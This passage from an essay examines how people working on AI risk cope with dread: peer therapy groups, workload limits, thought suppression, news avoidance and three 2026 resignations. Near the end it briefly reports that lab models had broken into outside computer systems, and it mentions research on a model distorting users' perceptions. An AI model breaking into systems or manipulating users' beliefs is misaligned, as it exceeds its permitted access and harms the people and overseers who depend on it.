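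Head and Harada (2017) interviewed a small group of climate scientists in Australia, who managed painful feelings about the future by stressing their professional detachment, pushing emotions aside, joking and switching off from work. They enjoyed their research, but staying calm enough to do it took effort. This suggests that working on a danger does not reliably relieve dread about it.

Both groups resemble AI workers in that they face a global threat that one person can barely affect and that many friends ignore. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* describes climate anxiety as a potentially rational response that can move people to act, and many AI researchers say the same about their own anxiety. But the students were mostly campaigning in their spare time and could take a break. A safety researcher may be unable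 to get away from the subject, and doing much more of the same activity could have the opposite effect. A capabilities researcher's own work is also part of what she dreads, whereas climate scientists don't warm the planet by studying it. The comparison therefore works best for people outside the labs who feel helpless and could join others in taking action.

Trials of action as a treatment are only beginning. *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People*, published in December 2025, describes a plan to give 50 people aged 14 to 25 either usual care alone or usual care plus training in handling their emotions and taking meaningful action on the climate. A study of that size can show whether the training is practical, but little about how well it works.

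Taking action probably helps only if the person believes it could work. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that people in the field usually burn out from lack of hope rather than overwork. Someone who thinks her project will fail, and that she will die if it does, gets no relief from working on it. The post first advises asking whether the work is likely to help, and stopping if it isn't. Someone pursuing a long shot for good reasons should choose one she enjoys, so that the time is not wasted if it fails.

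The post also recommends picturing success for a few minutes a day and spending more time with hopeful people. This advice is based only on its author's personal observation. A researcher who chooses friends for their optimism may feel better, but her forecasts may also become more optimistic.

### Peer groups and therapists

The nearest thing to a trial among people who work on AI comes from the CBT Lab, an online programme run by the nonprofit Rethink Wellbeing. According to Rethink Wellbeing (2026), groups of about six people meet for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, and again in week 12, led by a trained volunteer. With reading and practice, the course takes four or five hours a week. It is free apart from a refundable deposit, whereas private therapy or coaching typically costs $100 to $200 an hour. Participants come from the effective altruism community and have included staff of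 the Center for AI Safety, but most of the published figures combine people who work on AI with other participants.

Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of "The CBT Lab", a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, followed 218 participants over three years. The questionnaires they used scored depression from 0 to 24 and anxiety from 0 to 21. A depression score of 10 is the usual sign that someone may need a proper assessment.

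| Year | Average depression score at the start | After 12 weeks | Change in anxiety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8.72 | 6.78 | −1.81 (not significant) |
| 2024 | 9.90 | 7.31 | −1.17 (not significant) |
| 2025 | 8.58 | 6.22 | −2.05 (significant) |

Participants also rated their wellbeing and productivity higher, and they attended more than 80% of sessions. The improvements were moderate and similar each year, and most participants had only mild symptoms to begin with. But the study had no untreated group, and people tend to sign up for help when they feel unusually bad, so many would have felt better three months later anyway. The paper, which has not yet passed peer review, states that it cannot show that the programme caused the change.

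In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing hoped to run a randomised trial in 2024, but the study it eventually registered, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, let people choose between versions of the programme. Its "controls" were therefore people taking other versions. One version taught Internal Family Systems, and another had far fewer guided sessions. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in results between these and the standard groups, although people in the version with less guidance attended only about half their sessions. With 37 to 57 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Rethink Wellbeing could learn more by randomly assigning applicants to start now or wait three months, then comparing the two groups before the second one starts.

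Rethink Wellbeing claims in *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) that its 2024 course gave participants the equivalent of eight more working hours a week. Participants worked an average of 2.7 hours longer, and their self-rated productivity rose by about 19%, which the organisation converted into another 5.2 hours. The figures cover only the 48 of 59 participants who finished the surveys, so they leave out those who gave up. Counting longer hours as a benefit is also questionable for people whose most common complaint is that they can't stop working.

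Therapists who know the field can spare clients from having to explain it at length and from the hasty reassurance they often get elsewhere. But it may be hard to connect these therapists with clients. One directory for the effective altruism community lists 80 therapists, coaches and similar providers, yet one coach had received only about a dozen enquiries from that community, outside conferences, in almost five years of coaching. Confidentiality can also be an obstacle, because a lab employee may worry that she can't describe an unreleased model to anyone outside the company.

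A therapist can also be too close to the field. She may consider a 70-hour week normal, or know the client's manager socially. A critic of the rationalist community has warned that people whose colleagues, friends and mental health support all belong to the same group have nobody outside it to notice when the group goes wrong. An ordinary therapist who knows nothing about AI can still treat insomnia or panic attacks, provided she doesn't insist on debating the risk of extinction.

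Greenberg's team asked people what had helped most. Among people who had tried each method, those who had tried therapy, medication, or talking to friends and family were the most likely to mention it. Greenberg suggests telling friends, for example, that the job means thinking about AI all day and that this is disturbing, without arguing that the danger is real. Most people can sympathise with that even if they think the danger is nonsense.

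### Workload, leave and the cause of the strain

One objection to all these methods is that they try to help the worker without changing the work. Some staff at Britain's AI Security Institute blamed tight testing deadlines for their stress. Acceptance training might help a tester endure a tight deadline, but extending it by two weeks would remove the problem and probably improve the test.

Managers can also limit working hours for a whole team, which individuals can't do. A researcher who goes home at six while her colleagues stay until ten may look less committed, but if everyone has to stop at six, nobody gains status by staying late. Such a limit is hardest to keep in an organisation whose leaders believe that humanity has three years left, because every exception will seem justified. There appears to be no published trial of workload limits or extra leave among AI workers, so the case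 for them rests on experience in other jobs and on common sense.

Taking leave is a good remedy for exhaustion but a poor one for problems with other causes. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* describes many people its author knows who took weeks or months off and came back to exactly the same problem, because overwork had not caused it. The relief is likely to fade for a tester who returns to the same deadlines, or an engineer who returns to work she thinks is wrong. An employer who offers only time off may not learn why people need it.

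Support could start earlier than it usually does. The post that described newcomers' fears proposes including regular sessions with a therapist in fellowships and jobs. These sessions and a free service for the whole field would cost about $300,000, according to a guess in the post. Greenberg's respondents advised newcomers to act on the first signs of trouble, such as poor sleep or waking up tense every morning, and to keep friends who work in other fields. Greenberg, who lives in New York, was shocked that on visits to the Bay Area he couldn't have a single conversation, even at parties, that wasn't about AI.

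A more troubling version of the objection is that the distress may be justified. If a capabilities researcher feels sick about her work because it is dangerous, a therapy that makes her calm and productive benefits her employer and may harm everyone else. Rethink Wellbeing calls its programme an impact multiplier, but whether a larger impact is good depends on the participant's job.

This is a reason for therapists not to assume that the client should keep her job, but it isn't a reason to withhold treatment. No one has a duty to stay miserable as a protest, and an exhausted, frightened person will find it hard to judge whether to resign and even harder to argue with her managers.

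### When strain becomes illness

Most people in Greenberg's survey were under strain but did not appear to have a clinical disorder. Rest, company, a peer group or a change of duties may be enough for them. Illness tends to affect parts of life unrelated to its apparent cause. A researcher under strain may dread the next model release but still enjoy dinner with friends, whereas someone with major depression may feel low or lose interest in almost everything for most of the day, for weeks, and find it hard to sleep, eat or concentrate.

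*Burnout, depression, and AI safety* suggests two ways to tell whether hopelessness about AI is causing a low mood or is a symptom of it. A person who feels equally hopeless about her relationships and her health probably has a problem that goes beyond AI. She can also look back over several years. If she used to feel fine even though she already thought humanity's chances were poor, something else may have changed. These are sensible questions to take to a doctor, but depressed people are not reliable judges of their own condition. Fear of AI can also set off an illness that needs its own treatment.

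The methods in this section do not replace that treatment. Rethink Wellbeing excludes people in acute crisis from its groups, and Scammell and DivineMango warn that conversations about extinction can make existing conditions worse. A researcher who can no longer function, who has stopped sleeping but feels full of energy, or who has become convinced that she has personally doomed the world should see a doctor promptly. If she is thinking of killing herself, she needs a crisis line or the emergency services the same day, however likely it is that AI will end humanity.

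## Whether avoiding the subject or leaving the work helps

Therapy, peer groups and longer deadlines help people carry on. Someone working on AI could instead push the frightening thoughts away, stop following the news, or resign. Psychologists call each of these avoidance, meaning a way of keeping a distressing subject out of mind, and therapists tend to distrust it. We can learn little about one form from evidence about another, because a researcher who stops following the news may still be training the model, and one who resigns may still think about AI all day.

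### Pushing the thought away

The usual warning against suppressing thoughts goes back to a 1987 paper by Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*. In the experiment it reported, 34 students in Texas said aloud whatever came into their heads. Half of them first spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever it came to mind. The bear came up about six times on average. They then spent five minutes trying to think of it, and it came up about 22 times. For the other students, who began by trying to think of the bear, it came up only about 16 times.

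When students tried not to think about the bear, the thought almost always returned after they had finished a sentence and fallen silent. People who feel fine at work but frightened when they go to bed may recognise this. In a second experiment, students who had one specific thing to think about instead were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards.

Daniel Wegner later explained the rebound with two mental processes. One is an effortful search for something else to think about. The other is a nearly effortless check for the suppressed thought, which keeps that thought from fading. When a person tires or gives up, the search ends, but the thought still comes to mind easily.

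*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) pooled 31 studies of thought suppression. After people stopped suppressing a thought, it rebounded whether or not they had been under mental load, such as stress, time pressure or a second task. While they were still suppressing it, the thought became more frequent only if they were under such a load. A tester with a deadline is under load for much of the week, so she is badly placed to keep a thought out.

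The rebound may not be real. Smaller studies in the 2020 analysis tended to report larger effects, which often happens when researchers publish striking results but not dull ones. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reports that the rebound was no longer statistically significant after a correction for this. In 46% of the cases, the effect had been in the opposite direction. The same correction did not overturn the finding that people can usually suppress a thought while they are trying to.

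In *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, Mamat and Anderson (2023) tested whether practising suppression helps people. They recruited 120 adults from 16 countries during the pandemic and trained them over video calls for three days. Each participant listed 20 recurrent fears, along with hopes and everyday events. Each fear had to be about a specific event that could happen within two years. Sixty-one participants practised suppressing eight of their fears, and the other 59 practised on neutral events.

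A word that reminded participants of a feared event appeared for four seconds. They had to recognise the event, keep looking at the word, and block any thought or image of the event. They did this 36 times for each event. Afterwards, they remembered fewer details of the fears they had suppressed than of similar fears they had left alone, and found the suppressed fears less vivid and less upsetting. Six of the 61 participants said their suppressed fears had become more vivid, but five said the same of the fears they had left alone.

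The people who suppressed fears also improved more in overall mental health than those who suppressed neutral events, but the difference was only just statistically significant and had disappeared three months later. People in the fear group were by then still less depressed than before the training, and the most anxious among them had kept the largest gains. About four in five participants said they had kept using the technique, although nobody had asked them to.

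These results conflict less than they seem to. Wegner's students had to avoid thinking of the bear for five minutes, which required them to remember what they were avoiding. Mamat and Anderson's participants faced reminders and stopped the thought for a few seconds each time, whereas people who avoid a subject usually try to avoid reminders too. Most healthy people can probably put a thought aside for a while without ill effects later, though less easily when they are tired or stressed. The evidence that practising this improves mental health comes largely from one experiment.

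Suppression is a poor choice for people with post-traumatic stress or obsessive-compulsive disorder, who typically have intrusive thoughts however hard they try to block them. Therapies in which they face the thoughts work better for them. But facing a thought is not always best. Niczyporuk describes a once-popular practice in which people talked through a traumatic event soon after it happened. Studies found it useless or even harmful, and the World Health Organization does not recommend it. An alarming test result is different from such a trauma, but a manager who calls the team together to discuss their feelings about one might still let people go home if they prefer.

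Suppression also differs from acceptance, in which a person lets the thought stay, but the difference may be smaller than therapists suppose. *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* raises the possibility that "letting go" of a thought in mindfulness practice is a form of suppression.

Whether suppressing a thought helps someone who fears AI depends largely on the thought. A safety researcher who keeps picturing her daughter's death learns nothing from the image and can suppress it without changing her estimate of the risk. But if she suppresses the thought that her team skipped a safety test, she loses her reason to report it. Niczyporuk warns that blocking such thoughts completely can leave people unprepared for real threats, and suggests that brief suppression is safer. Similarly, in one established treatment for worry, people put off a worry until a set time and place.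 A researcher who starts thinking about resigning at midnight could leave the question for an hour set aside on Saturday.

Suppression can also work too well. Niczyporuk cites experiments in which people who suppressed memories of their own immoral behaviour later found those memories less intrusive and less upsetting. That is welcome if the offence was a rude remark ten years ago, but a capabilities researcher who suppressed her doubts in the same way might sleep better and continue work she would otherwise have stopped.

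### Following the news

Avoiding information is easier than avoiding thoughts, because a person can choose not to open an article. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) counts this as active avoidance only if she knows the information is available and would turn it down even if getting it took no money, time or effort. By that definition, someone who has never heard of AI risk isn't actively avoiding information about it, and neither is a researcher who skips a paper because she has no time.

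Golman and colleagues explain why people turn down free information, even though in the simplest economic models it can never make a lone decision-maker worse off, since she can ignore it. Beliefs are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves, so people protect the ones they like. Investors, for example, look at their accounts less often when the market has fallen. People can also read something and avoid thinking about what it implies, much as Yoshua Bengio did with Stuart Russell's book.

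Someone who stops reading about AI could drift from not knowing how dangerous it is to assuming that it isn't. People at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited illness, often do something similar. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it, and a genetic test can tell them whether they will. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that few people at risk take the test before they have symptoms, and that those who don't take it tend to make plans, for instance about retirement, as if they were healthy. It is reasonable not to want the answer, but a person who hasn't been tested still has a high chance of developing the disease.

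Many people in the field have the opposite problem and can't stop reading about the danger. Because they keep checking, they never learn that an ordinary day would have been just as safe if they hadn't. The same is true of Spencer Greenberg's friend, who checks the weather before every flight.

AI may be far more dangerous than flying, but as Luisa Rodriguez pointed out in the 80,000 Hours interview, following every development doesn't make anyone safer. The friend's checking at least affects whether he boards the plane, while a researcher who reads about a new model late at night usually does nothing differently afterwards. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, people who check the news find no new danger and are only reminded of an old one. At that rate, someone who checked 20 times a day would find a new danger at most about four times a week.

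Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and on many days he doesn't want to read even that. He accepts that people who work on AI need more, but suggests that they choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest. Having such a system also helps them feel that they can stop looking. He compares it to a to-do list, which stops people from worrying about forgotten tasks only if they trust that everything is on it.

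Someone who follows the subject on a fixed schedule still learns what happened, unlike someone who avoids it. If she reads one good summary a week, she learns of important news three or four days late on average, and she checks about 50 times a year instead of the 7,300 times of someone who looks 20 times a day. The delay would matter to someone who defends a hospital's computers and needs to hear of a new kind of attack within hours, but it hardly matters to a theorist who is deciding what to work on next year. Either of them can ask a colleague to phone about anything that can't wait.

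People also scroll because they are tired. Greenberg points out that many people open social media to unwind and end up tenser. He recommends replacing it with something that meets the same need and that they will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog. Replacing it with work would fail because work doesn't provide rest.

### When attention is worth its cost

The best case for looking away is that attention always costs something and often achieves nothing. An hour spent reading about extinction uses up the hour and may spoil the evening. It is useful only if it changes something the reader does. For practical purposes, then, another hour of attention is worth it if:

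p × b > c

Here p is the chance that the hour will change what she does, b is how much better the new action would be for her and everyone else, and c is the time lost and distress caused. The condition applies to each hour separately, so the first few hours may be well worth spending even if the next thousand would be a waste.

A hospital porter who has no connection with AI can vote, write to his representative and decide how much to save. He could learn most of what he needs for these decisions in a couple of evenings before an election, and reading for an hour every night would not change his vote much. Once he has read enough to decide, he can ignore the subject with a clear conscience, and friends who call him complacent should be able to say what he ought to do differently.

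A student choosing a career is in a very different position, because she is about to commit some 80,000 hours. Suppose she spends 40 hours reading and talking to people, and that this has only a one in 50 chance of moving her to a better career. On average, the research repays the time if that career is more than 2.5% better:

1/50 × 80,000 × 0.025 = 40 hours

This leaves out her distress, but one career could easily be far more than 2.5% better than another. Once she has chosen, more reading is worth much less until she has another decision to make.

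A lab employee has the strongest reason to pay attention to AI risk, because her choices affect other people. She can refuse a task, report a missing test, change teams or resign. But this is a reason to follow information that could affect those choices, such as the safety results for her own model. A stranger's latest forecast of when AGI will arrive probably couldn't affect them.

A serious weakness of the condition is that anyone can meet it by being stubborn. An engineer who has decided to stay whatever she learns has made p zero, so more information is useless to her. But the fault lies in her decision, and the condition doesn't excuse it. She also can't know p before she looks, since the fact that would change her mind may be in a report she hasn't opened. It is safer to look properly from time to time, and to decide beforehand what would make her act.

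Valentine (2022), who helped found the Center for Applied Rationality, makes a more radical case for looking away in the LessWrong essay *Here's the exit*. He argues that many readers who dread AI are caught in something like an addiction. In his view, they were in pain before they heard of AI, and thinking about doom gives them a way to explain that pain and distracts them from it. His rule of thumb is that a person whose emergency responses are running isn't seeing reality accurately unless her survival depends on what she does in the next few minutes. He wants such readers to stop and calm down before they try to do anything about AI.

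Some readers recognised themselves in this. Critics objected that he was claiming to know what went on in strangers' minds, and that his theory left readers no way to disagree, because anyone who insists that the danger is real can look like an addict defending a habit. His rule is also too strong. If a woman's heart races when a doctor tells her she has cancer, she has understood her situation, even though she has months to act. An unhappy childhood may explain why someone finds doom gripping, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. His advice to calm down first is still sensible, and doesn't depend on the theory.

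A more general objection to looking away is that the danger is still there. An engineered pathogen would kill people who had muted the news along with everyone else. But this is a reason to pay attention only if attention helps. The objection is stronger for groups. One person can hardly affect AI policy, but if ten million voters each ignore the subject for that reason, politicians will have little reason to care about it. Even so, those voters can influence politicians by spending a few hours on the issue and voting, without being frightened every night.

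Choosing ignorance can also be wrong. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had students choose between taking $6 and leaving a partner $1, or taking $5 and leaving the partner $5. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, students saw only their own payment but could click a button to see their partner's for free, and 44% didn't click. Many people evidently behave well when they know the consequences but would prefer not to know them.

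The philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who harms a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen because he hasn't read the latest issue of his medical journal. He is doing his best when he treats the baby, so any blame has to attach to his earlier decision not to read the journal. American law has a related idea called wilful blindness. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind only if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

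A lab engineer comes close to that description if she suspects that her model failed a safety test and stays out of the meeting where her colleagues will discuss it. Never reading essays about the end of the world is different, because she has a duty to know what her own work does, much as the doctor has a duty to know about oxygen, but not to know everything frightening written about AI.

### Three resignations

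Leaving the job might relieve the strain of the work, the sense of complicity, or neither. It might also change the risk from AI. Three researchers who left in 2026 gave different reasons.

Mrinank Sharma announced on Monday 9 February that he was leaving Anthropic. The same week, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* also reported the departure of an OpenAI researcher over ethical concerns. Sharma had joined in 2023, and one of his last projects examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model was distorting people's perceptions or reinforcing harmful beliefs. In his farewell letter, he wrote about the world's crises and about having repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The New Indian Express. He also felt called to write and planned to study poetry, so what troubled him was only part of his reason for leaving.

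Hieu Pham posted about the existential threat of AI that same week, while he was still at OpenAI. He left later that year, and he was the only one of the three who publicly connected his departure with his own health.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Monday 7 September 2026, according to the clearest report, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), though other reports differ on the date. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged researchers at the labs to consider what the next few years would feel like, and whether to keep working quietly or call for different conditions.

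There appears to be no public account of whether any of them felt better afterwards. Sharma had a plan for a different life, but that doesn't show that it worked. Pham went home to Vietnam, which may have helped, but SBS doesn't say whether he recovered. Coxon didn't escape the subject, since within a week he was on the BBC discussing a strong chance that humanity would end. According to The News International, he said former colleagues were thinking of buying rural property in case society became unstable. People who make such plans would presumably still be afraid if they left the work.

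The closest thing to a trial of resigning comes from people in ordinary jobs. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2021) invited people who were struggling with a decision to settle it by tossing a coin. On important questions, such as whether to quit a job, those whose coin landed on making a change were more likely to make it, and were happier six months later, than those whose coin landed on carrying on. Because the coin was random, the two groups should have been similar to begin with. But they were volunteers who reported their own happiness, and presumably few believed their employer might end the world. The result suggests that someone who has been undecided for months may be too cautious about leaving, but it is much weaker evidence on whether dread of AI goes away.

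Before resigning, an employee could get some evidence about whether leaving would help her. If she feels better after two weeks away from work while still following the news, the job itself was probably causing much of the strain. If she feels better only in a week without news, changing her routine may help more than changing employers. If neither helps, resigning may not help either, and she would lose colleagues who understand her fears. Feeling better after two weeks off could also just mean that she needed a holiday, so she may want to wait before deciding.

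Leaving is more certain to relieve a capabilities researcher of complicity, though it can't undo what she has already contributed, as Joseph Rotblat recognised. It may not end her involvement either. If she keeps her shares in the lab, she still profits when it succeeds, and if she moves to a rival, she is just helping to build a different system.

For a safety researcher such as Sharma, leaving can replace one reason for guilt with another. He no longer contributes his name and skill to a company in the AI race, but he also gave up leading the team that studied how its model could harm people. Someone who feels guilty mainly about failing to prevent a catastrophe may feel guiltier after leaving.

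A person who leaves can feel at peace without having changed the risk. The effect of leaving on the risk depends partly on how easily the lab can replace her and partly on what she says when she goes. Coxon's announcement prompted two senior colleagues to speak publicly. Evan Hubinger agreed with him and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Five days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published his essay asking the industry to slow down.

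Coxon deserves only part of the credit for that essay, because by then more than a thousand lab employees had signed the July statement and models from both companies had broken into outside computer systems. He also failed to persuade some people, including the chief executive of Hugging Face, who compared asking Coxon about extinction with asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Still, his departure probably drew more attention to the danger than a silent one would have. Sharma's letter also spread widely, but it named so many crises that a reader could agree with all of it and still not know what Anthropic should do.

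Departures can also change the lab. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 are seriously worried about extinction. If half of them resign and one in ten of their 15 replacements is worried, the number of worried people falls to 16 or 17, leaving fewer people to object when a manager wants to skip a test. A lab that struggled to hire good replacements might slow down instead, and those who left might do more good outside. But if the worried people had kept the lab careful, their leaving could increase the danger even while improving their own lives.
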